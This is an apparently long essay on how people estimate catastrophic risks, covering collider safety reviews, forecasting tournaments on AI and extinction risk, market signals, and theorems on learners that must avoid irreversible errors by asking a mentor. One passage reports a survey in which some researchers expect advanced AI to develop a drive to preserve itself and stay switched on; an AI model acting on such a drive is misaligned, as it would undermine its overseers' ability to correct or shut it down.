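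About one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and Price treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. If a single safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, it can bring the risk within that limit only if the chance of catastrophe without the argument is already below 1 in 10,000. One argument is therefore unlikely to be enough for a hazard that many experts take seriously.

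### Colliders in court

Opponents asked an American judge to stop the LHC in 2008, and the collider started up later that year. Courts generally have the power to halt activities that endanger life. In a 1946 case about mining beneath a railway, an American appeals court said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". In 1997, by contrast, a federal court in Hawaii weighed calculated costs and probabilities and refused to block the launch of a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium.

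Johnson thinks this kind of weighing fails for an experiment like the LHC. The court would need neutral experts, but about half of the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. All five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety came from CERN's theory division. John Ellis, one of the five, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". The safety case also used some physics, such as Hawking radiation, that the collider itself might test.

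CERN avoided giving a probability. Its chief scientific officer said officials had instructions to describe the probability as zero, not as very small. This may have prevented some misunderstanding, since the public can mistake an upper limit for a best estimate, but it also left a judge with nothing to use in a calculation. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance". The safety group changed this to "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then described the group's report as proof.

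Johnson would have judges assess the people and the argument instead of the physics. They could ask who stands to lose if the experiment stops, how the community treats dissent, and how many judgment calls the safety case requires. They could also compare what experts say about their own experiment with what the same experts say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, called the risk from LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent", but warned that financial experts had ignored unlikely events and had conflicts of interest.

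These questions help a judge who cannot check the equations estimate P(*A*). The reversals between 1999 and 2008 are fair evidence that confident statements on this subject could be wrong. So is a 2007 accident in which an LHC magnet unit burst during a test because of a simple design error that four engineering reviews had missed. But people with a stake in the answer can still be right, and Johnson's questions do not help estimate P(*X* | not *A*). A judge who relied on them alone could end up stopping any experiment that only its own specialists understand.

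### Estimates built from scenarios

Physicists could at least base their arguments about collider risks on well-tested laws. Analysts of engineered pandemics and advanced AI have no comparable theory, so they use a wider mix of methods, from computer models to surveys of experts. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed these methods in 2020 and judged them on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and value to policymakers. They found no single best method, but complained that researchers often repeat figures from poor applications of a method when better applications exist. Seth Baum replied that the easier methods generally give worse results, so good estimates take more work. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability, and that analysts should do this work where it could affect a decision.

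*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for assessing AI risk that borrows from insurance. American insurers already estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. One official exercise describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and specifies the wind conditions. Insurers then report how much they would expect to pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers.

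Carpenter and colleagues would make this a regular process and add probabilities. One group writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, such as a terrorist who uses a model to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. Separate underwriters estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much damage it would do. The first group combines these estimates with what has actually happened, publishes the result and writes another story. A scenario with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year and a loss of $50 billion would add $5 million a year to the expected loss.

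Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters is a sensible precaution that CERN's safety reviews lacked. In a mathematical model, the process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. It can also calm fears, because a vague danger may look much less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

Detail can also mislead. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner on that morning is close to zero, so underwriters have to price the whole class of attacks that the story represents, and the classes must not overlap if they are to be added up. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. And underwriters learned their trade on losses that happen often enough for them to discover their mistakes, while these losses are too rare for that.

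The method also can't show how many dangers nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined and those they haven't imagined. Each new story moves a catastrophe out of the last group but doesn't show how many remain. The designers of Castle Bravo could have estimated every reaction on their list perfectly and still got the yield wrong, because the lithium-7 reaction wasn't on it.

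## Do good forecasters have a record that counts for extinction risks?

Superforecasters are people selected for their measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, typically ones that resolve within two years. That record makes them obvious people to ask about extinction, but it includes no extinctions and very few questions that took decades to answer.

### The 2022 tournament

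The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts mostly worked on existential risks in universities, research laboratories or think tanks.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes and describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams, with superforecasters and experts kept separate. Later the organisers mixed the two groups, and finally the teams read one another's arguments. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. On the long-range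 questions, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. They also paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments.

These were the median probabilities for the period up to 2100, where a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
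| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute notes that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the experts' figure for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, so the ratios are almost the same. People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear war and disease. Someone's estimate for one hazard may therefore reflect a general view of how dangerous the world is as much as any knowledge of that hazard.

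The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have worried about extinction for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out before the end (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters).

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction a probability about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were used to small probabilities, but an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still distort their estimates substantially.

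### Four months without agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite payments for persuading people and four months of discussion.

This is odd if both sides were reasoning well. It is evidence for an expert that 80 good forecasters have heard the arguments and still say 1%, and for a superforecaster that the specialists still say 6%. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

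That pattern has an innocent explanation too. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain this way.

Participants who later commented on the results gave more mundane reasons for the lack of agreement. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime. Others mentioned hastily written notes, teammates who were mostly anonymous, and the limits of arguing in comment threads. The tournament is therefore good evidence that this format does not produce agreement, but weaker evidence that nothing else would.

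### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

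But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancel. The median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Both groups were badly surprised by AI. Four questions asked how soon language models would reach certain results, three on standard tests and one at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

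| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four tests aren't independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, which is that language models improved very quickly. Counted as one test, they favour the experts by somewhere between two and four to one, compared with about 65 to 1 if the ratios are multiplied as though the tests were independent. The experts' lead on AI also does not show that they judge technology better in general, since they were further out on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50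 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts seem to have expected more change everywhere, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on energy.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. But the most accurate people did not cluster around one view of extinction, which would have given that view some support. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

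In this data, people's forecasting records don't correlate with their views on extinction, so nobody can settle the dispute between 1% and 6% by pointing to who has forecast better so far. This applies both to the superforecasters' record, which people often cite to dismiss the experts, and to the superforecasters' misses on AI, which people can now cite to dismiss the superforecasters.

The result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-range questions. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a weak link could go undetected. Individual scores are also noisy. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and only 38 questions here had answers. Most participants were also fairly good forecasters, and the effect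 of skill is hard to detect among people with similar amounts of it.

A strong correlation would have been difficult to interpret anyway. Suppose the most accurate quarter of participants had all put extinction at 0.1%. Some of their accuracy would probably have come from expecting little to change, a habit that works well over two or three years. The same habit leads to a tiny estimate for extinction, whether or not the true risk is tiny. (This is a milder form of the trouble with the Brier score, which favours a forecast of zero whenever only survivors do the grading.)

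We also can't settle the question directly by waiting. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, a 1% chance of extinction is 0.013% a year, and a 6% chance is 0.079%. Surviving three years favours the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.002.

### Forecasts made decades ago

Some records cover longer periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders, even in the short run. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders.

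This is modestly encouraging, because it suggests that knowledge that helps over five years can still help over 25, at least on some topics. But several countries have acquired nuclear weapons, so specialists could learn from past cases and test their forecasts against later ones, which they couldn't do for extinction.

Other old forecasts are harder to use. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked for lessons in past forecasting exercises covering ten years or more and found little of value. The forecasts were often too vague to grade, the information needed to check them was hard to find, and few forecasters had said how confident they were. One of the clearer forecasts, made in 1980, was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. That is close, but without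 a stated probability it can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated, and population is one of the easiest things to extrapolate.

The tournament should eventually produce a better record. Its next group of questions will have answers in 2030, and others in 2050.

### A panel that keeps answering

In November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it describes in *Introducing LEAP*. The institute surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years, so researchers can see how their views change.

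The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. If progress was slow and AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress was rapid and AI matched or surpassed the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert put it at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

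Without specifying a speed, the experts' median for 2100 was 5%. It helps to put that beside the earlier tournament and beside forecasts that the institute collected from four leading AI models in September, in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The questions are similar but not identical:

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% | 9% |
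| Experts, 2022 | 12% | 20% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, 2026 | 12.3% | 19% |

The panel's experts gave an overall figure much closer to the 2022 superforecasters' figure than to the 2022 experts'. AI advanced enormously between the two surveys, so events are unlikely to have made experts less worried. More likely, the institute recruited different kinds of experts, and a survey's estimate of expert opinion depends heavily on whom it invites.

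The same difficulty arises with AI models. One matched superforecasters on a benchmark of short-range questions in July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a small and statistically insignificant lead for ten professional forecasters over a team of the ten best AI systems. So the models are about as good as superforecasters by the measure that made superforecasters worth asking. Yet their estimate for AI catastrophe is more than twice that of the panel's experts, and the four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models also learned from human writing, which includes many arguments about these numbers, so their estimates are hardly independent.

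### Too slow on AI

The panel is recent, but some of its forecasts can already be checked. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared several sets of forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast faster progress than most, but he expected AI to take until 2030 to reach a particular score on a hard mathematics benchmark, and it had nearly reached that score by September 2026.

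The errors haven't all been in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters expected scores close to 90% on one coding benchmark by the end of the year, but the best systems ended nearer 80%.

If the panel is too slow on AI, is it also too low on AI risk? Its own conditional forecasts suggest a limited correction. Suppose, ignoring intermediate cases, that someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance. With risks of 10% and 2%, the overall risk by 2100 is

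0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% raises the risk to 6%. That increase matters, but it is smaller than the gap between the two groups in 2022. People disagree mostly about how dangerous very capable AI would be, and we can't settle that from a record of underestimating how fast AI progresses.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute compared how 264 experts and superforecasters from the panel rated AI's likely importance in 2040, on a ten-level scale, in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The average rating rose slightly, by 0.20 levels among the experts and 0.39 among the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median date for human-level AI is now 2047, slightly sooner than the experts' 2050.

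### Why experts disagree

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first full report, attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own stated uncertainty. So even if someone could identify the right expert, roughly half of the spread would remain.

Some disagreement comes from the wording of questions. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but 69 years seems too long a gap for adoption alone to explain. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions about risk.

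*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a tool with no goals of its own that someone can always switch off, while those in the other expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The survey also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least worried people were the least familiar with such ideas.

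Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. That might help, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and people who find the ideas weak have less. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers. The survey is better evidence that these beliefs cluster than that unfamiliarity with the concepts makes people less worried. If the beliefs do cluster, forecasts from people in the same cluster share assumptions, and averaging them removes less error than averaging the same number of independent forecasts would.

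### Guessing what others will say

Researchers have looked for something to grade in place of the missing outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose grading people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. The main method is reciprocal scoring. An organiser sets up two groups of skilled forecasters who do not communicate, and scores each person by the distance from the other group's median. If *q* is the person's forecast and *m* is the other group's median, the penalty could be

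(*q* − *m*)²

which anyone can calculate the same day. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest answers. People who have to match strangers without talking to them look for an answer that everyone can find, and if each expects the others to aim for the truth, the truth is the obvious place to meet.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers became known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This shows that people can forecast well without expecting anyone to check the outcome.

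It is less clear that reciprocal scoring still works when no one in either group has ever seen such an outcome. Suppose the other group's median for extinction is 1%, and one forecaster has found a good argument that the risk is 10%. That forecaster receives a penalty of 0.0081 for stating 10% and none for stating 1%. Unless the other group is likely to find the same argument, the forecaster scores best by keeping quiet about it. Any number that everyone settles on gives everyone a perfect score. On ordinary questions, forecasters who drift towards a shared mistake eventually learn of it from the outcome, but reciprocal scoring alone never corrects them.

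In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This might mean that better judges are less worried, but the pattern could also arise simply because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose everyone guesses that the group's median lies halfway between its real value and their own estimate. If the median is 1%, a person who believes 1% guesses it exactly, while one who believes 20% guesses 10.5%. The first person looks more skilled, but if the median were 20%, the second would, whatever the true risk.

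Readers can also mistake a prediction about opinions for a prediction about events. The panel's launch report corrected one such error. Respondents had predicted what share of panellists would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, but the institute had presented their answers as the probabilities of those descriptions. A respondent who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 20% for a scenario they think has no chance.

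### Questions that pay off sooner

Another approach is to find events that will happen or not within a few years and that ought to change people's minds about the long-range risk. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *C* the earlier event. Suppose someone gives *X* 5% and *C* 20%, and would move to 13% if *C* happened and to 3% if it did not. (Weighted by their chances, those two figures average 5%, as they must if the person's beliefs are consistent.) The average squared change in that person's estimate is

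0.2 × (0.08)² + 0.8 × (0.02)² = 0.0016

The average squared change in the estimate is also how much learning about *C* would improve the expected Brier score for *X*. A more dramatic event might be less useful. If *C* has only a 1% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 30%, the average squared change is about 0.0006, because *C* probably won't happen and the estimate would barely change if it didn't.

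The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) applied this approach to AI risk by asking experts to name events and estimate the probabilities on each branch. The institute reported that the resulting questions were more informative than those on existing forecasting platforms. But this measure of informativeness relies on the forecasters' own statements about how they would change their minds. It misses any event that none of them thought of, and if they all misunderstand how a catastrophe would come about, they will agree that the wrong events are informative.

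A question can also help show which of two camps forecasts better only if they give it different probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so most of those results will have a likelihood ratio close to 1. One exception is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AI has reached human-level generality, which experts gave 9% and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, though only as judges of how fast AI advances, and a no would favour the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1.

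The panel's questions include events closer to the danger itself. Its median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031, when people will be able to check whether the event has happened.

Conditional forecasts are easy to mistake for claims about causes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an election. Voters may throw out the governing party because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy will tend to follow that party's defeat without the defeat having caused it. The same could happen with a pause in AI development. Suppose governments pause only when the danger is obvious, and the pause cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. When the danger isn't obvious, there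 is no pause and the risk is 1%. Forecasters would correctly give a higher risk with a pause (10%) than without one (1%), even though pausing halves the risk. The experts' fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress may likewise partly reflect other differences between those two worlds.

Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now testing them on a strategy game, Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see its effects. Skill at the game may not carry over to politics, but the tests should at least show how much less accurate forecasters are when asked what would happen if a decision were changed than when asked what will happen.

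### Putting opponents together

The tournament's large teams did not reach agreement, so researchers tried a smaller, more focused debate called an adversarial collaboration. In this format, people who disagree design a test together, and each side says in advance which results would change its mind.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. Neither group moved far towards the other, and the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage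 point out of 20.

The two groups were much closer on a longer and broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. So much of the dispute seems to be about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be. That is useful to know, even though the groups' forecasts for 2100 did not converge.

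Failing to agree may be better than agreeing for bad reasons. If the two sides had both settled on 2%, readers would probably have treated that number as a finding, but people who spend weeks together can converge out of politeness or fatigue. Agreement is evidence mainly when both sides can name the argument that changed their minds. Even when both sides accept a question as a fair test, they can draw the wrong conclusion from its answer if they share a false belief about what the answer means.

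### What prices can show

Traders have money at stake, and market prices combine many people's information. An analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms found that the probabilities generally matched outcomes but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026).

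No one who bets on extinction in a market can collect. A contract that pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives avoids this problem, but we could learn very little about the risk of extinction from its price. At an interest rate of 3%, a dollar paid 74 years from now is worth about 11.2 cents today. The contract would be worth 11.1 cents to someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and 10.5 cents to someone who gives it a 6% chance. Raising the interest rate to 3.1% would change the price by more than the difference between those two values.

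Interest rates might themselves contain a forecast. People who expect the world to end have less reason to save and more reason to borrow and spend, and if enough of them did so, lenders could charge more. In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

*r* = ρ + θ*g* + *h*

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and *h* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. Someone who believes in the danger doesn't have to wait for the outcome to gain from it, because the gain comes from spending early.

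Small changes in extinction risk are hard to detect in interest rates. Going from a 1% to a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 adds less than 0.07 percentage points to *r*, and bond yields can move that much in a day. A yearly risk of 1% would be large enough to notice, but so would an extra percentage point of growth, and AI could bring either. We therefore can't tell from a high interest rate alone whether investors expect a boom or a disaster. A low rate is some evidence that they expect neither soon, though strong demand for safe investments and other factors also push rates down.

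Sarma and colleagues count investment in AI as a meaningful signal because investors have money at risk. That investment is evidence about whether AI will be capable and profitable. Extinction would make every investment equally worthless, so fear of it gives investors no reason to sell one company's shares and buy another's.

Market prices can also stay wrong when most traders share a mistake. If traders misjudge an ordinary company, better-informed traders can profit once its results come out. A trader who thinks the market underestimates extinction risk makes money on long-term bonds only if other traders come to agree while markets still exist. Otherwise the trader can benefit only by borrowing and spending, and few people can borrow enough to affect the price.

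## Can a learner avoid fatal errors without ever making one?

Most computer programs that learn from experience do so by trying something, observing the result and adjusting. Computer scientists have studied what such a program can achieve when it cannot recover from a single wrong action. Their theorems show fairly precisely what a learner needs in place of experience.

### Regret and states with no way back

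Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the reward the best policy (rule for what to do in each situation) would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than time, so the average regret per step falls towards zero. A learner can achieve this by trying every action often enough to find the best one, because early losses hardly matter when averaged over millions of later steps.

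This approach fails if some states are irreversible, meaning that the learner can never leave them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. In one world, pressing button A earns the learner 1 point every time, while pressing button B traps it in a state where it earns nothing. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. A learner that does not know which world it is in can find out only by pressing a button. Whatever method it uses to choose, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two worlds.

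Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error. Some assume that it can get from any state to any other, and others assume that it returns to the start after each attempt. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to achieve low regret under such assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested in simulation how much learners depend on resets to a fresh start. A robot arm learned to move an object around a table, and could not retrieve the object if it fell off. As the target moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for learners without resets, but stayed at zero for learners with them. When the researchers added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended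 with the object out of reach.

### How small risks compound

Suppose a learner has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, provided it has survived so far. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. Over 10,000 steps, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, the learner would need a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 per step. Any fixed risk, however small, eventually brings the chance of survival close to zero.

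Even a learner that becomes safer with experience may not survive. Suppose its risk is 1/2 at step 2, 1/3 at step 3, and so on. Its chance of surviving to step *N* is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*N* − 1)/*N* = 1/*N*

Over 1,000 steps, the average risk is only about 0.65% per step, and it keeps falling towards zero. This learner is doing well by the usual standard, but it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving all those steps. If the risk fell as 1/*n*² instead, the chance of survival would never drop below one half. Survival depends on the total risk over all steps, so a low average is not enough.

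### A learner that can ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model around this requirement. In each round, the learner meets a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he or she would do. The payoff of an action is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of surviving every round. Its regret is

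mentor's chance of surviving all *T* rounds − learner's chance of surviving all *T* rounds

The aim is for this total to approach zero as *T* grows, along with the share of rounds in which the learner asks. The learner never sees the payoffs, because people observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was.

The learner also needs to apply an answer to more than one situation. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which means that if the learner copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk is at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a constant.

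They then prove that this is not enough in general. Even if the mentor is certain to survive, any learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof uses a world where each situation is a number between 0 and 1. They divide that range into many equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is right there, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others.

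Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and *L* is 1. The learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Local generalisation keeps the risk from each one below 1 in 20,000, and the average is 1 in 40,000. But the chance of surviving them all is about

*e*^(−450,000/40,000) ≈ 0.000013

or 1 in 77,000. The proof works only if the number of sections lies between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would add so little risk that the learner would have at least a 61% chance of surviving even if it guessed wrong every time.

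### When asking is enough

That world requires a mentor whose choices can switch arbitrarily between neighbouring situations. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could master in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. The formal conditions limit how many arbitrary patterns of choices the class can contain. Under that assumption, their algorithm's regret and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both fall to zero.

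The algorithm keeps a list of policies the mentor might be following. It queries the mentor at random moments and gives less weight to policies that disagree with the answers, which limits the number of mistakes. Before acting, it also checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation. If not, it queries the mentor, which limits the risk each mistake adds. The total added risk is at most the number of mistakes times the most risk that one mistake can add.

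If a single number describes each situation, the number of mistakes over *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*^(1/3), while the risk from each shrinks as *T*^(−2/3), so the total risk falls as *T*^(−1/3). More rounds can mean less total risk because the algorithm uses a stricter test of similarity when it has to run for longer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner would make about 100 mistakes in a million rounds, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of 1%. It would also ask roughly 100,000 questions, or one every ten rounds.

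### Rewards and similar states

A learner usually has to do something useful as well as survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that earn rewards where actions can have permanent effects. It compares the learner's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and follow their own paths. Some earlier work compared the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, a learner that has pressed the wrong one of Kosoy's buttons counts as performing perfectly, because nothing it does can help any more.

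The extension shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model also earns almost as much as the mentor in this one. Roughly, an algorithm that leaves the mentor's path can lose at most *T* rewards of 1 point each, so if the total probability of a harmful departure approaches zero, the expected loss grows more slowly than *T*.

This relies on knowledge carrying over between similar states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped above 3 mm, a suitable measure of similarity would have to treat the two spots as very different. Their algorithm needs to recognise unfamiliar states perfectly, which they acknowledge is a major open problem. People also get this wrong. Ariane 5's flight was too different from Ariane 4's for the old guidance software, though the two may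 have looked similar enough.

A learner has to ask much more often when states are complicated. If describing a state takes *n* numbers, the number of questions grows as *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)). Again ignoring constants, a learner would ask in about 3% of a million steps if *n* is 1, and in about 53% if *n* is 10.

### Agents that try everything

Some researchers have instead looked for agents that need no mentor and eventually act as well as possible in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that for such an agent, with probability 1, every possible event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible. The agent is therefore either destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation,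 because an agent that can do much in the real world can usually also destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the environment does not offer near-perfect rewards forever.

The proof shows that the agent can never stop experimenting. Suppose it gives up on some course of action after 50 attempts. In some possible world that fits everything it has seen so far, a 51st attempt would bring perfect rewards forever. An agent that never makes that attempt would not be optimal in that world, so it does not meet the definition. The agent must therefore keep trying everything, including dangerous courses of action. If one of these has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving *k* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as *k* grows.

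One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

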